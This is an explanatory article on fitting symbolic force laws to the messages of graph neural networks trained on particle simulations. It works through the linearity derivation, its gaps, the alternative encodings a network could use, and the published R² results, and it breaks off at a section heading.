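# Symbolic regression on the messages of graph networks trained on physical simulations

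## What are the messages in a graph network, and why fit equations to them?

A graph network is a neural network for data made up of objects and the connections between them. For each connected pair of objects, it computes a list of numbers called the message. It then adds up the messages that arrive at each object and uses the sum to predict something about that object. Researchers often train these networks to predict the motion of simulated particles. Since 2019, a few studies have examined what the messages contain after training. Under some training conditions, the messages are a linear transformation of the forces between the particles, and a program that searches for short formulas can fit a force law to them.

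### From pairs of particles to an acceleration

The networks in this line of work have two learned parts, an edge function and a node function. Each is an ordinary neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes until the outputs are close to given targets.

The computation starts from a description of each particle. For particles in a plane, *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) uses six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for charge and one for mass. The edge function, φ^e, takes the descriptions of a receiving particle and a sending particle and returns the message for that pair. The researcher fixes the number of components in a message, the message dimension L, before training. The same edge function is used for every pair, so with n particles it runs n(n−1) times, once for each ordered pair.

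Next the network adds the messages arriving at a particle, component by component. The summed message again has L components, however many particles contributed to it. Finally the node function, φ^v, takes the receiving particle's own description together with its summed message and returns the prediction, here an acceleration. For particle i, with description vᵢ, and with the sum running over all other particles j:

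predicted acceleration of i = φ^v( vᵢ , Σⱼ φ^e(vᵢ, vⱼ) )

This structure resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a force acts between every pair of bodies, the forces on one body add up to a net force, and the net force divided by the body's mass is its acceleration. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), which set out the general form of the architecture, gives the example of planets, where the inner function could compute the force of one planet on another and the outer function could compute a planet's future state. The sum is also the same whatever order the planets are listed in, whereas a plain network that takes n planets as one long input could, in the worst case, treat each of the n! possible orderings as a separate problem.

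The comparison with Newton describes only what the functions could compute. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) warn under their diagram of the network in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* that the comparison is for explanation only. Both functions are arbitrary, and messages often have many more components than a force, which has two in a plane and three in space (the force dimension, D). Above all, the training data don't label any message as a force. They contain positions, velocities, masses and charges as inputs, and accelerations as targets. Training compares predicted with true accelerations and adjusts the weights of both functions together to reduce the error. Unless the researcher adds another constraint, training shapes the messages only through their usefulness for that prediction.

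### Three bodies, worked through

Suppose three uncharged bodies are at rest in a plane. Body A has mass 2 and is at the origin, body B has mass 3 and is at (1,0), and body C has mass 4 and is at (0,2). Each pair attracts with a force equal to the product of their masses divided by the squared distance between them, with the gravitational constant set to 1.

B pulls A along the x-axis with a force of 2×3/1² = 6, or (6,0) as a vector. C pulls A along the y-axis with a force of 2×4/2² = 2, or (0,2). The net force on A is (6,2), and dividing by A's mass of 2 gives an acceleration of (3,1). If the network followed this Newtonian calculation exactly, its values would be as follows.

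| Step | Graph network | Newtonian mechanics | Numbers for body A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | descriptions of A, B and C | masses and positions | 2 at (0,0); 3 at (1,0); 4 at (0,2) |
| Edge function, run on each pair | two messages | two pairwise forces | (6,0) and (0,2) |
| Sum | summed message | net force | (6,2) |
| Node function | prediction | acceleration | (3,1) |

The training data contain only the top and bottom rows. The two middle rows are just one possible way to get from one to the other.

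If the edge function itself divides by A's mass, the messages are (3,0) and (0,1), and the node function only has to return their sum, (3,1). Tan and colleagues point out that this arrangement is mathematically equivalent to the first, and they use it to explain why several of the formulas they recovered omit the receiving particle's mass.

Or suppose the edge function sends the sum of the two force components followed by their difference. The messages become (6,6) and (2,−2), which add up to (8,4). The node function can recover the net force by taking half of 8+4, which is 6, and half of 8−4, which is 2. Dividing (6,2) by the mass gives (3,1) again. Messages like these are linear transformations of the forces, since each component is a weighted sum of the force components. Infinitely many such transformations lead to the same accelerations, so an error measured on accelerations alone is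 the same for all of them. We can therefore expect a message to match the force at most up to a linear transformation.

A graph network can also get the right answer with no force in its messages. If the messages have six components, the edge function could copy B's mass and position into the first three and C's into the last three, provided it has a rule for telling the senders apart, such as a threshold on mass. The summed message would be (3,1,0,4,0,2), and the node function could do all of the physics and still predict (3,1) for the three bodies here. In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this kind of solution cheating and note that it might break when another body joins the system.

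Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence about what a network computes internally. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits well, even for solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of true force vectors and had it predict forces elsewhere. The predicted forces were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no sense as laws of gravitation and differed from one slice of the data to another. A transformer of this type has no built-in place where the influence of one body on another appears by itself, so the finding does not carry over directly to graph networks. But it makes it unsafe to infer from good predictions that a network has learned the forces, so the messages themselves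 need to be examined.

### R², symbolic regression and the force laws

In a simulation the researcher knows the true forces and can compare them with the messages directly. The usual comparison fits each message component with a weighted sum of the true force components plus a constant, and reports R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the fit) / (sum of squared deviations of the component from its own mean).

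An R² of 1 means the fit is exact, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the mean. In the sum-and-difference example, R² is 1 for both components, although neither message equals a force. Because R² uses squared errors, a few close encounters with very large forces can affect it more than thousands of distant pairs.

Unlike R², symbolic regression is useful even when nobody knows the force. Ordinary regression fixes the form of a formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers, while symbolic regression also searches over the form. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking rows of data (x₁, …, xₙ; y) and finding an expression f such that y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), built from pieces such as addition, division and exponentials. A long enough formula can fit almost anything, so the search trades error against complexity.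 People did this by hand long before computers. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the example of Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit and which Kepler found by looking for patterns in Tycho Brahe's observations.

For the messages of a graph network, one row of data is one pair of particles. The inputs are the masses m₁ (receiver) and m₂ (sender), the charges q₁ and q₂, the displacements Δx and Δy from receiver to sender, and the distance r. The output is a single message component. If the messages are plain forces, the pair A–B supplies a row with m₁=2, m₂=3, Δx=1, Δy=0, r=1 and output 6, and the pair A–C a row with output 0. On those two rows the formula 6Δx does as well as Newton's. With thousands of rows at varied masses and distances it fails, and m₁m₂Δx/r³ should win. (The cube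 is no slip. To get the x-component of a force one multiplies its size by Δx/r, so the power of r in the formula is one higher than in the name of the law.)

Four force laws recur in the experiments. The last two columns give the size of the force on body A in the example, using charges of size 1 for laws that involve charge.

| Law | Force on the receiving particle | From B, distance 1 | From C, distance 2 |
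|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r | attraction of size m₁m₂/r | 6 | 4 |
| 1/r² | attraction of size m₁m₂/r² | 6 | 2 |
| Charge | size 1/r² for unit charges; like charges repel, unlike attract | 1 | 0.25 |
| Spring | 2(r−1) towards the sender; a push when r is below 1 | 0 | 2 |

Cranmer and colleagues simulated all four in 2020, in two and three dimensions and with four or eight particles. They also simulated a damped spring and a force that switches off at short range. Their simulator adds 0.01 to every distance so that no force becomes infinite, which would lower B's pull on A under the 1/r² law from 6 to about 5.88. The spring force does not depend on mass, but the resulting acceleration does, because it is the force divided by the mass.

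One reason to fit a formula is that the network has too many weights for anyone to read a force law off them. The edge function in the 2020 paper has two hidden layers of 300 units. With six input numbers per particle and 100 message components, it has about 124,000 weights, standing in for a formula with four variables.

Training a network first can make symbolic regression easier than fitting the accelerations directly, because one particle's acceleration depends on all the other particles at once. The trained network supplies inputs and outputs for the inner and outer functions separately, so each can be fitted alone. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical count. If each function needs a search through 10⁹ candidate formulas, a search for both together must consider 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas two separate searches need only 2×10⁹. They also tried fitting the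 accelerations directly, using a formula-search program named Eureqa on six bodies under the 1/r² law. The program converged on an expression for one body's acceleration that fitted badly and made no physical sense. One failed run is weak evidence, but the counting argument is general. It assumes that the network has divided the problem so that each function can be written as a short formula, which the copying solution above shows is not guaranteed.

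### Where the idea came from

The architecture goes back to the interaction network in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016). This network uses one function to compute an "effect" for each sender and receiver, sums the effects, and uses a second function to predict the receiver's velocity at the next time step. On gravitating systems of six bodies, its mean squared error was 0.25, compared with 76 for a version with every effect set to zero, so the effects evidently carried information the prediction needed. The simulator computed forces at every step, but the network was not given these forces as labels. Each effect had 50 components, while a force in these simulations has two, and Battaglia and colleagues did not report comparing the effects with the forces.

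The 2018 paper on graph networks extended the design to allow optional features for each connection and for the whole system. The later force experiments leave these features out. The paper also uses balls joined by springs as an illustration, suggesting that the output of the edge function "might correspond to the forces or potential energies" between two balls, but it doesn't test this with an experiment.

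Cranmer, Xu, Battaglia and Ho turned this idea into a testable hypothesis in their 2019 workshop paper. They set the message dimension equal to the force dimension and sketched an argument that the messages of a perfect predictor must then be linear transformations of the forces. They tested this on simulated gravity and a hanging string, and used Eureqa to fit a formula to the messages of one trained network. The 2020 paper extended the work to networks with 100 message components, with and without penalties that favour compact messages, and to more force laws, energies and a simulation of dark matter. It also changed the prediction target from a change in velocity to acceleration. Tan and colleagues have since repeated the force experiments in a general software package and added a method that switches off message components during training.

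Cranmer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no earlier work had explicitly identified the forces in a graph network. The significance of this claim depends on whether the messages of a trained graph network are the forces, up to a linear transformation. It also depends on how much that result relies on sparse messages, a message dimension that matches the force, and other choices the researchers made already knowing the answer.

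## Why would a message be a linear transformation of a force?

Nothing in the training data labels a message as a force, so if trained messages resemble forces, the resemblance needs an explanation. Cranmer and colleagues gave one in 2019, in a half-paragraph derivation they called a "non-rigorous proof-like demonstration". It concludes that if a graph network predicts perfectly and its messages have the same dimension as the forces, then the messages are linear transformations of the forces. Cranmer and colleagues repeated the argument in 2020 as a "rough mathematical explanation", and Tan and colleagues restated it in 2026. The core of the argument is sound, but the experiments did not meet all of its assumptions, and each failed assumption allows the messages to differ from the forces in a particular way.

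### The derivation, line by line

For a receiving particle with a fixed description vᵢ, the node function depends only on the summed message, so we can write it as φᵢ. We write fₖ for the force from sender k and eₖ for the message for that pair. We ignore mass for now, so the network's target is the net force.

1. Forces add up, so the net force is Σ fₖ.
2. The network predicts perfectly for any number of senders: φᵢ(Σ eₖ) = Σ fₖ.
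3. "Any number" includes one, and with one sender each sum has a single term: φᵢ(eₖ) = fₖ.
4. Substituting line 3 into the right side of line 2 gives φᵢ(Σ eₖ) = Σ φᵢ(eₖ). For two messages a and b, φᵢ(a + b) = φᵢ(a) + φᵢ(b). Mathematicians call such a function additive.
5. A continuous additive function is linear. Adding a message to itself gives φᵢ(2a) = 2φᵢ(a), the same reasoning covers every fraction, and continuity fills the gaps between fractions. So φᵢ multiplies the summed message by a matrix Aᵢ.
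6. If L = D and Aᵢ has an inverse, then eₖ = Aᵢ⁻¹fₖ. Each message is a linear transformation of its force.

The sum-and-difference messages in the three-body example come from multiplying each force by the matrix M = [[1,1],[1,−1]]. The node function multiplies the summed message (8,4) by the inverse of M, which is M/2, to recover the net force (6,2). Multiplying the individual messages (6,6) and (2,−2) by M/2 gives the forces (6,0) and (0,2), which also add up to (6,2). Decoding the messages before adding them gives the same result as adding them first, as line 4 requires.

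If messages encode forces nonlinearly, the node function generally can't recover the net force from their sum. Suppose the edge function sent the cube of each force component. With one sender, the node function could recover the force by taking cube roots. But if C is replaced by a body of mass 4 at (2,0), that body pulls A along the x-axis with a force of 2, in addition to B's 6, for a net force of 8. The cubes are 8 and 216, which sum to 224, and the cube root of 224 is about 6.07 instead of 8.

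Lines 1 to 4 follow exactly from the assumptions by algebra. Lines 5 and 6 need slightly more than the papers give. The papers go from additive to linear without mentioning continuity, but the step is valid because these neural networks are continuous functions. A more serious gap is that line 4 applies only to messages that the edge function produces. When L = D, those messages must fill a region of message space, because a neural network cannot map a thin curve of messages onto a whole plane of forces, and linearity follows. When L is larger than D, the messages may lie on a thin curve or sheet, and line 5 can fail.

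On line 6, the 2020 paper treats the map as invertible once the dimensions match. Equal dimensions are not enough, since the matrix [[1,1],[1,1]] has no inverse. The step is still valid because forces can point in any direction, while a 2×2 matrix with no inverse can only produce vectors along a single line. The paper also predicts that the messages will be "mathematical rotations" of the true vectors, but the derivation does not prove this, since M, a reflection combined with a stretch, works as well as any rotation.

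No trained network predicts perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly additive function must be nearly linear. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that a function whose deviation from additivity never exceeds ε is within ε of an exactly additive function. If a network's error never exceeded δ, line 4 would be off by at most 3δ, and the node function would be within 3δ of a linear map. But this argument requires a worst-case bound over all possible messages. Training controls only the average error over a sample, and the error in close encounters may be far above that average.

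### Force or acceleration?

With mass included, line 2 becomes φᵢ(Σ eₖ) = Σ fₖ/mᵢ. For a single receiver, the argument still holds because mᵢ is a constant and dividing by it is linear. The difficulty is that the matrix Aᵢ can differ between receivers, because the node function and the edge function both take the receiver's description as an input. They can use one matrix for heavy receivers and another for light ones, as long as both use the same matrix for a given receiver.

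The simplest case is the choice between sending forces and sending accelerations, which came up in the three-body example. In discussing the limitations of their method, Tan and colleagues use this choice to explain why the receiver's mass, m₁, is missing from the 1/r and 1/r² laws they recovered.

The ambiguity between force and acceleration was already present in 2019, when Cranmer and colleagues recovered the formula (0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r² for the 1/r law. They described it as a linear combination of the components of the "true force", m₂r̂/r, where r̂ is a vector of length 1 along the line between the bodies. If the force is m₁m₂/r, then m₂r̂/r is the receiver's acceleration. The formula search could not have distinguished the two, because its inputs were Δx, Δy, r and m₂, without m₁. In 2020 the search had both masses, but the published formula for the 1/r² law in three dimensions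 still contained only m₂.

These networks do not always send accelerations. In the spring and charge simulations, the acceleration contains 1/m₁ but the force contains no mass. The formulas published for those laws in 2020 and 2026 also contain no mass.

| Law | Masses in the force | Masses in the acceleration | Masses in the published message formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r and 1/r² | m₁m₂ | m₂ | m₂ |
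| Charge | none | 1/m₁ | none |
| Spring | none | 1/m₁ | none |

The messages match accelerations under the gravity-like laws and forces under the other two. In both cases, m₁ is missing from the message. The papers do not point out this pattern, but a plausible cause is that leaving m₁ out gives the edge function one fewer variable to handle. The formula search also favours short formulas, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern fully, because a formula that wrongly dropped m₁ would fit badly. Cranmer and colleagues drew the masses from a distribution in which about a third lie more than a factor of 2.7 away from 1.

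Someone who does not know the law in advance could read a message formula proportional to m₂/r² as either a force that ignores the receiver's mass or an acceleration under Newtonian gravity. Swapping the two bodies helps to decide. A and B pull each other with equal and opposite forces of 6, but A accelerates at 3 and B at 2. If the messages in the two directions are equal and opposite, they behave like forces.

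The derivation allows the matrix to depend on any of the receiver's properties, not only its mass. For instance, the edge function could rotate each force by an angle that depends on the receiver's position, and the node function could rotate the sum back. The derivation would still hold, but a single linear fit across all receivers might give an R² near zero. The experiments measure R² on pooled data, so a high value shows that the network learned nearly the same matrix for every receiver, which the derivation does not predict.

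### A constant added to every message

Line 3 requires the network to predict correctly for a single sender too, but the training data contained no such case. The 2019 n-body simulations had six bodies, the 2020 ones had four or eight, and those of Tan and colleagues had four.

When the number of senders never changes, the edge function can add a constant to every message and the node function can subtract the total. In the three-body example, adding (5,5) to each force gives the messages (11,5) and (5,7), which sum to (16,12). The node function subtracts (10,10) to get the correct net force, (6,2). If a fourth body of mass 1 is added at (−1,0), it pulls A with a force of (−2,0), so its message is (3,5) and the sum becomes (19,17). Subtracting (10,10) now gives (9,7), while the true net force is (4,2). The error is (5,5), the constant in the extra message, which the node function does not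 subtract.

This is the only new freedom that a fixed number of bodies creates when L = D, provided there are at least two senders. The published derivation does not cover the case, but a short argument does. Hold the receiver and all but two senders fixed. Two senders with the same message must exert the same force, because exchanging them leaves the summed message unchanged. So the force is some function g of the message, and for the two remaining messages a and b, g(a) + g(b) can depend only on a + b. Change a by a small step h and b by −h. The sum stays the same, so whatever force one sender gains the other must lose:

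g(a + h) − g(a) = g(b) − g(b − h).

Since a and b were arbitrary, a given change in the message changes the force by the same amount wherever it starts. If the messages fill one connected region, g must be a linear function plus a constant. The argument does not apply when there is only one sender, so a network trained only on two-body systems could send the cubes of the force components without losing accuracy.

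For a bottleneck network trained on four or eight bodies, the 2019 conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form that allows an added constant. Cranmer and colleagues evidently expected this in 2020, since their target formulas for the search end in "+ b". The constants they recovered were small, −0.0025 for a spring law and −0.038 for the force that switches off at short range. Tan and colleagues found 0.032 for a spring and 0.086 for charged particles. Constants this small could be real offsets or fitting errors.

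An offset that is the same for all receivers does not lower R², because the fit includes a constant. An offset that varies with the receiver would lower R², even though the node function could subtract it just as easily. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) handles a similar freedom in a different class of interaction models by convention, centring every interaction term and collecting the averages in a single intercept. Such a convention makes two trained models comparable, but it cannot show which offset a network used internally for its prediction.

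### Messages with more components than the force

Suppose next that L is larger than D and that the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. The node function is still linear in the summed messages, but its matrix now has more columns than rows, so it maps some directions in message space to zero. The edge function can output anything along those directions without affecting the prediction.

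A third component of the messages to body A might hold the sender's mass. The messages would then be (6,0,3) and (0,2,4), their sum would be (6,2,7), and the node function would not use the 7. In a two-dimensional simulation, a message of 100 components has at least 98 directions that the node function does not need. Setting them to zero would not reduce the prediction error, so a penalty on message size could make a difference.

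Irrelevant content can also be mixed into the components that carry the force. If the first component is the x-force plus the sender's mass, the second is the y-force, and the third is the mass, then B sends (9,0,3) and C sends (4,2,4). The sum is (13,2,7), and the node function recovers the net x-force as 13 − 7 = 6. The first component is not a linear function of the force, but the force can still be computed exactly from the full message.

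The published fits try to express each of a few chosen message components as a weighted sum of force components. In the example above, that fit would fail for the first component, but a fit from the whole message to the force would succeed. For L > D, the derivation supports only a fit from message to force, so a poor result on individual components does not show that the forces are absent from the message.

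### Encoding the senders instead of the forces

Messages need not contain forces at all when they have spare components and the number of bodies is limited. In the copying scheme described earlier, the edge function needed a rule for telling the senders apart, but a neater encoding works without such a rule.

Suppose a receiver is at 0 on a line, with senders of mass 1 at positions 1 and 3. If the edge function outputs (x, x²) for a sender at position x, the messages are (1, 1) and (3, 9), and their sum is (4, 10). The positions can be recovered from this sum. They add up to 4 and their squares add up to 10, so their product is (4² − 10)/2 = 3, and the only two numbers with sum 4 and product 3 are 1 and 3. From these positions, the node function can compute the pull on a receiver of mass 1 under a 1/r² law, which is 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11, even though the edge function computed no forces.

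The code fails with three senders, because two sums cannot determine three positions. Senders at 1, 5 and 6 give the same summed message, (12, 62), as senders at 2, 3 and 7. The true pulls are about 1.07 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, and no node function can return both numbers for the same input. The rule for two senders gives no answer here, since no two real numbers have a sum of 12 and squares that add up to 62.

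This code also shows the gap in line 5. A network trained on one sender as well as two can still fit the data with it. The network decodes (1,1) to a pull of 1, (3,9) to 1/9, and their sum, (4,10), to 10/9, so the decoding is additive. But no matrix turns (x, x²) into 1/x² for every x. Additivity holds only for messages on a curve in the plane, so the node function can still be nonlinear.

The example illustrates a general result from work on neural networks that take sets as input. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) proves that sums with M components are enough to represent every continuous function of up to M numbers that ignores their order. The proof builds on a construction that uses sums of powers, as in the example. Varying the number of bodies during training therefore rules out such codes only if some training simulations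 have more bodies than the message can encode.

They also proved that M components are necessary in general. Some continuous functions, including the largest of the M numbers, cannot be represented with fewer components by any continuous encoding. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) extended this to approximation. If the sum has even one component too few, the worst-case error for some functions is no better than that of a model that always returns 0. D components are enough for the net force, so it is not one of these functions. The theorems limit a network's ability to recover the individual senders from the sum.

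In 2019 Cranmer and colleagues conceded that, even with L = D, an "elaborate encoding scheme" might let a network predict well with messages that are not linear transformations of the forces. Such schemes exist in theory. If the possible senders can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, sender c can send the single number 4⁻ᶜ, and the base-4 digits of the sum then show which senders are present. But two senders at almost the same position would have unrelated messages. Wagstaff and colleagues show that codes of this type are in general discontinuous everywhere, so a neural network cannot implement them. Together with the argument about fixed numbers of bodies, this makes such encoding much less of a concern than the 2019 wording suggests, at least for a bottleneck network that predicts almost perfectly.

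A standard network's messages have 100 components, and encoding every sender in a system of eight bodies under gravity in the plane takes only 21. Each of the seven senders contributes three numbers, its two coordinates and its mass. Summing each of the first seven powers of the masses over the senders gives seven components, which determine all seven masses. If no two masses are equal, the sums of x, mx, m²x, ..., m⁶x then give seven linear equations for the seven x-coordinates, and another seven sums do the same for y. *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) shows more generally that when some continuous function assigns each element of the set its own number, the required number of components grows only in proportion to the number of elements times the number of features.

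Training might never find such a code, because the node function would have to solve a degree-seven polynomial equation and then compute seven forces. A partial version, with some of the physics in each function, seems more likely. The 2019 paper suggests that something like this may have happened in networks with large messages that did badly when bodies were added.

### Designs that leave less freedom

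Most of these freedoms come from the node function, which can undo whatever the edge function does. Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, removed the node function. Their network adds up the D-component messages and divides the sum by the particle's known mass, so the edge function is the only learned part.

They state that training then leads the edge function to the exact pairwise force. For perfect predictions, this can be shown in two steps. Let d be the difference between a sender's message and its true force. These differences must add up to zero for every arrangement of senders. The total stays at zero when one sender is replaced and the others stay put, so d must be the same for every sender. Since these equal differences add up to zero, each one is zero. The message therefore equals the force, with no matrix, offset or code, even when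 the number of bodies is fixed.

In Han and colleagues' experiments on eight-particle systems, this design predicted accelerations slightly better than a network with a free node function, and its error on the pairwise forces was two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Part of that gap arises because they compared messages with forces directly, so a network that sent (6,6) in place of (6,0) would count as wrong even though it had encoded the force perfectly. They defend this stricter measure by arguing that a linear correlation with the force is necessary but not sufficient.

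The result of their second test is harder to explain. The free network's messages were not equal and opposite for the two directions of a pair, even in the spring simulation. A fixed matrix such as M would preserve that symmetry, since B would send A (6,6) and A would send B (−6,−6). The asymmetry suggests an offset, a matrix that varies with the receiver, or inaccuracy. When they added a training penalty for asymmetric messages, the free network improved but remained considerably worse at recovering forces. The derivation would suggest this result, because requiring symmetry does not rule out M.

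In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) replaced each body's unknown mass with a single learned number to divide by, and built in equal and opposite messages. By the same two-step argument, perfect predictions force each message to equal the true force times the ratio of the receiver's learned number to its true mass. Equal and opposite messages then require this ratio to be the same for both members of every pair, and so for all bodies. This leaves one overall scale undetermined, which Lemos and colleagues fixed by setting the Sun's number to 1. *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity, which arises when both the connection strengths and the interaction law are unknown, and also removes the free scale by normalisation.

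These arguments assume that one sender can change while the others stay where they are. In real trajectories the positions are correlated, so it is harder to show that only one interaction law fits the data. *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a simpler system, in which each particle's velocity is the average of the other particles' effects on it, plus random noise. Each effect depends only on distance and acts along the line between the two particles. There is no node function, so the summed effect shows up directly in the motion.

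Let h(r) be the difference between a candidate law and the true one. The data cannot separate the two laws if the errors cancel in every sum. Li and colleagues measure the cancellation with a quantity I, the average of h(r₁₂)h(r₁₃)cos θ over time and over repeated runs, where r₁₂ and r₁₃ are the distances from particle 1 to particles 2 and 3, and θ is the angle between the two directions. With N particles, the average squared error of the sums is proportional to

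(N − 2)I + ‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖² is the average of h² over the distances that occur. The data determine the law exactly when this expression is positive for every h other than zero. A negative I means that the errors from two senders tend to cancel, and the more particles there are, the less cancellation the condition tolerates.

Li and colleagues proved a stronger version of the condition for linear systems with suitable random starting positions, and for a class of nonlinear systems with three particles. *On the coercivity condition in the learning of interacting particle systems* (Li and Lu, 2020) extended it to any number of particles for a class of interaction laws. The 2019 paper leaves for future work both second-order systems, in which forces determine accelerations, and interactions that become infinite at zero distance, as Newtonian gravity does.

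## Do the messages of trained networks match the true forces?

The derivation implies that if a bottleneck network predicts almost perfectly, its messages should be close to linear transformations of the forces, but messages with 100 components can differ from such transformations much more. Cranmer and colleagues examined bottleneck networks in 2019, and in 2020 they compared them with networks whose messages had far more components than a force.

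### Six bodies and a hanging string

The 2019 experiments used four simulated systems. Three had six bodies each. One of these followed the 1/r law in two dimensions, and the other two followed the 1/r² law, one in two dimensions and one in three. The fourth system was a string of ten nodes in two dimensions, with both ends fixed. The force between its nodes varied as r², and uniform gravity acted on the whole string. Cranmer and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of each system, each lasting 1,000 time steps, with random masses and starting conditions.

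They trained a network on each system with L = D and three hidden layers of 128 units in both the edge and node functions. Then they ran the trained networks on 1,000 new simulations per system, recorded the messages, and linearly fitted each message component to the true force. For the 1/r law, they plotted the messages against the fitted values and found a linear relation. They reported similar relations for the other three systems, without R² values.

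This agrees with the derivation. But the 2019 paper has no such fit for a network with larger messages, so we can't tell from it whether the small message dimension was responsible. Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with larger messages, but used them only to compare predictions for different numbers of bodies.

The 2019 target, the change in velocity over a time step, also fits the derivation only approximately, because the forces change as the bodies move during the step. The 2020 networks predicted the instantaneous acceleration, which is exactly the net force divided by the mass.

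### The 2020 simulations

For the 2020 paper, Cranmer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each system, each lasting 1,000 time steps. They drew each coordinate of the starting positions and velocities from a standard normal distribution, so two bodies in two dimensions start about 1.8 apart on average. They assigned charges of +1 or −1 at random. The time step ranged from 0.001 for the 1/r² and charge laws to 0.02 for damped springs.

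The simulator computes each acceleration from the potential energy Uᵢⱼ of every pair,

aᵢ = −(1/mᵢ) Σⱼ ∇Uᵢⱼ

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the position of particle i. The networks therefore trained on exact accelerations, without the error that comes from estimating them from successive positions. Each snapshot was a separate example.

During training, Cranmer and colleagues also moved all the particles in a snapshot by the same random amount. This changes the positions but not the displacements between particles or the accelerations, so it produces extra examples without new simulations. Tan and colleagues, who followed the original code, describe the shift as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 and suggest that it imitates noisy data. The noise is almost certainly the same for every particle, because separate errors of that size would obscure the distances between particles,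 which are about 1.8, and leave the network almost nothing to learn from.

The 2020 paper gives two versions of the force that switches off at short range. Beyond a distance of 2, the force grows as r² in the main text but is a spring force according to the potential in the supplement.

### Four ways of training

Cranmer and colleagues trained four kinds of network on these data, all with two hidden layers of 300 units in each function. The standard network had 100 message components and no penalty on them. The bottleneck network had two or three components, as many as the force has. The other two networks also had 100 components, but one was trained with an L1 penalty and the other with a KL penalty, both of which discourage the use of unnecessary components.

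Without a penalty on messages, training minimises the average absolute error of the accelerations plus 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the squared weights. The L1 penalty adds

10⁻² × (1/Nᵉ) Σₖ Σⱼ |eₖⱼ|

where Nᵉ is the number of messages and eₖⱼ is component j of message k. In the three-body example, the messages to body A were (6,0) and (0,2). Their absolute sums are 6 and 2, the average is 4, and the penalty is 0.04. If a third component carries the sender's mass, the messages become (6,0,3) and (0,2,4) and the penalty rises to 0.075, with no gain in accuracy. Training therefore tends to shrink such a component towards zero.

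With the KL penalty, the edge function returns 200 numbers, a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ² for each of 100 components. The network then draws each component at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and sums the draws. The penalty is

(1/Nᵉ) Σₖ Σⱼ ½(μₖⱼ² + σₖⱼ² − log σₖⱼ²)

The KL penalty is lowest when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the component is pure noise and carries no information about the pair. For a component with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1, the penalty is about 6.3 higher. The L1 penalty is much weaker at the strengths used here, adding only 0.03 for a component with the value 3.

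### The fits

To compare messages with forces, Cranmer and colleagues picked D components from each network and fitted each one the same way as in 2019. They took the components with the largest variance in the standard and L1 networks, and those with the largest KL divergence in the KL network. A bottleneck network has only D components, so they used all of them. They report one R² per network and do not explain how they combined the two or three fits.

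| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, plane | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charge, space | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, plane | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, space | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², plane | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², space | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Spring, plane | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
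| Spring, space | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The bottleneck networks match the forces in all eight systems, with R² between 0.947 and 1.000, while the standard networks never get above 0.036. The L1 networks reach at least 0.977 on three of the laws and fail completely on charges. The KL networks range from 0.185 to 0.883. Noise could explain part of their shortfall if the fits used randomly drawn messages instead of their means.

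The L1 values for charges are 0.004 and 0.002, and the bottleneck network does at least as well as the L1 network in seven of the eight systems. Yet Cranmer and colleagues write that all the networks with limited messages correlate highly with the true forces, and that the L1 networks show the highest correlations.

They give no R² for damped springs or for the force that switches off at short range. With damping, it isn't clear what the true pairwise force is. The simulator splits the drag on a particle equally among its pairs, but the node function receives the particle's velocity and can compute the drag from that, so the messages need not contain any of it.

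Some of these R² values may depend heavily on a few close encounters. Under the 1/r² law, two bodies at a tenth of the distance exert 100 times the force on each other. Suppose a sample has 1,000 pairs with forces of +1 or −1, in equal numbers, and one close pair with a force of 100. A message component that is correct for the close pair and 0 for all the others has an R² of about 0.91. The messages for charges in the plane could therefore have large errors at ordinary distances despite their R² of 0.947. The spring force stays moderate when two bodies meet, so an R² of 1.000 for springs is stronger evidence that the messages match the true force.

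Code in *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a tutorial notebook for Tan and colleagues' SymTorch software, makes each fit twice, once with all the points and once without the 10% that have the largest errors. Those points are left out of both the fitting and the R² calculation. The second R² is more informative about ordinary pairs, but removing the largest errors raises R² almost automatically. Cranmer and colleagues (2020) do not mention removing any points.

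### Which true force?

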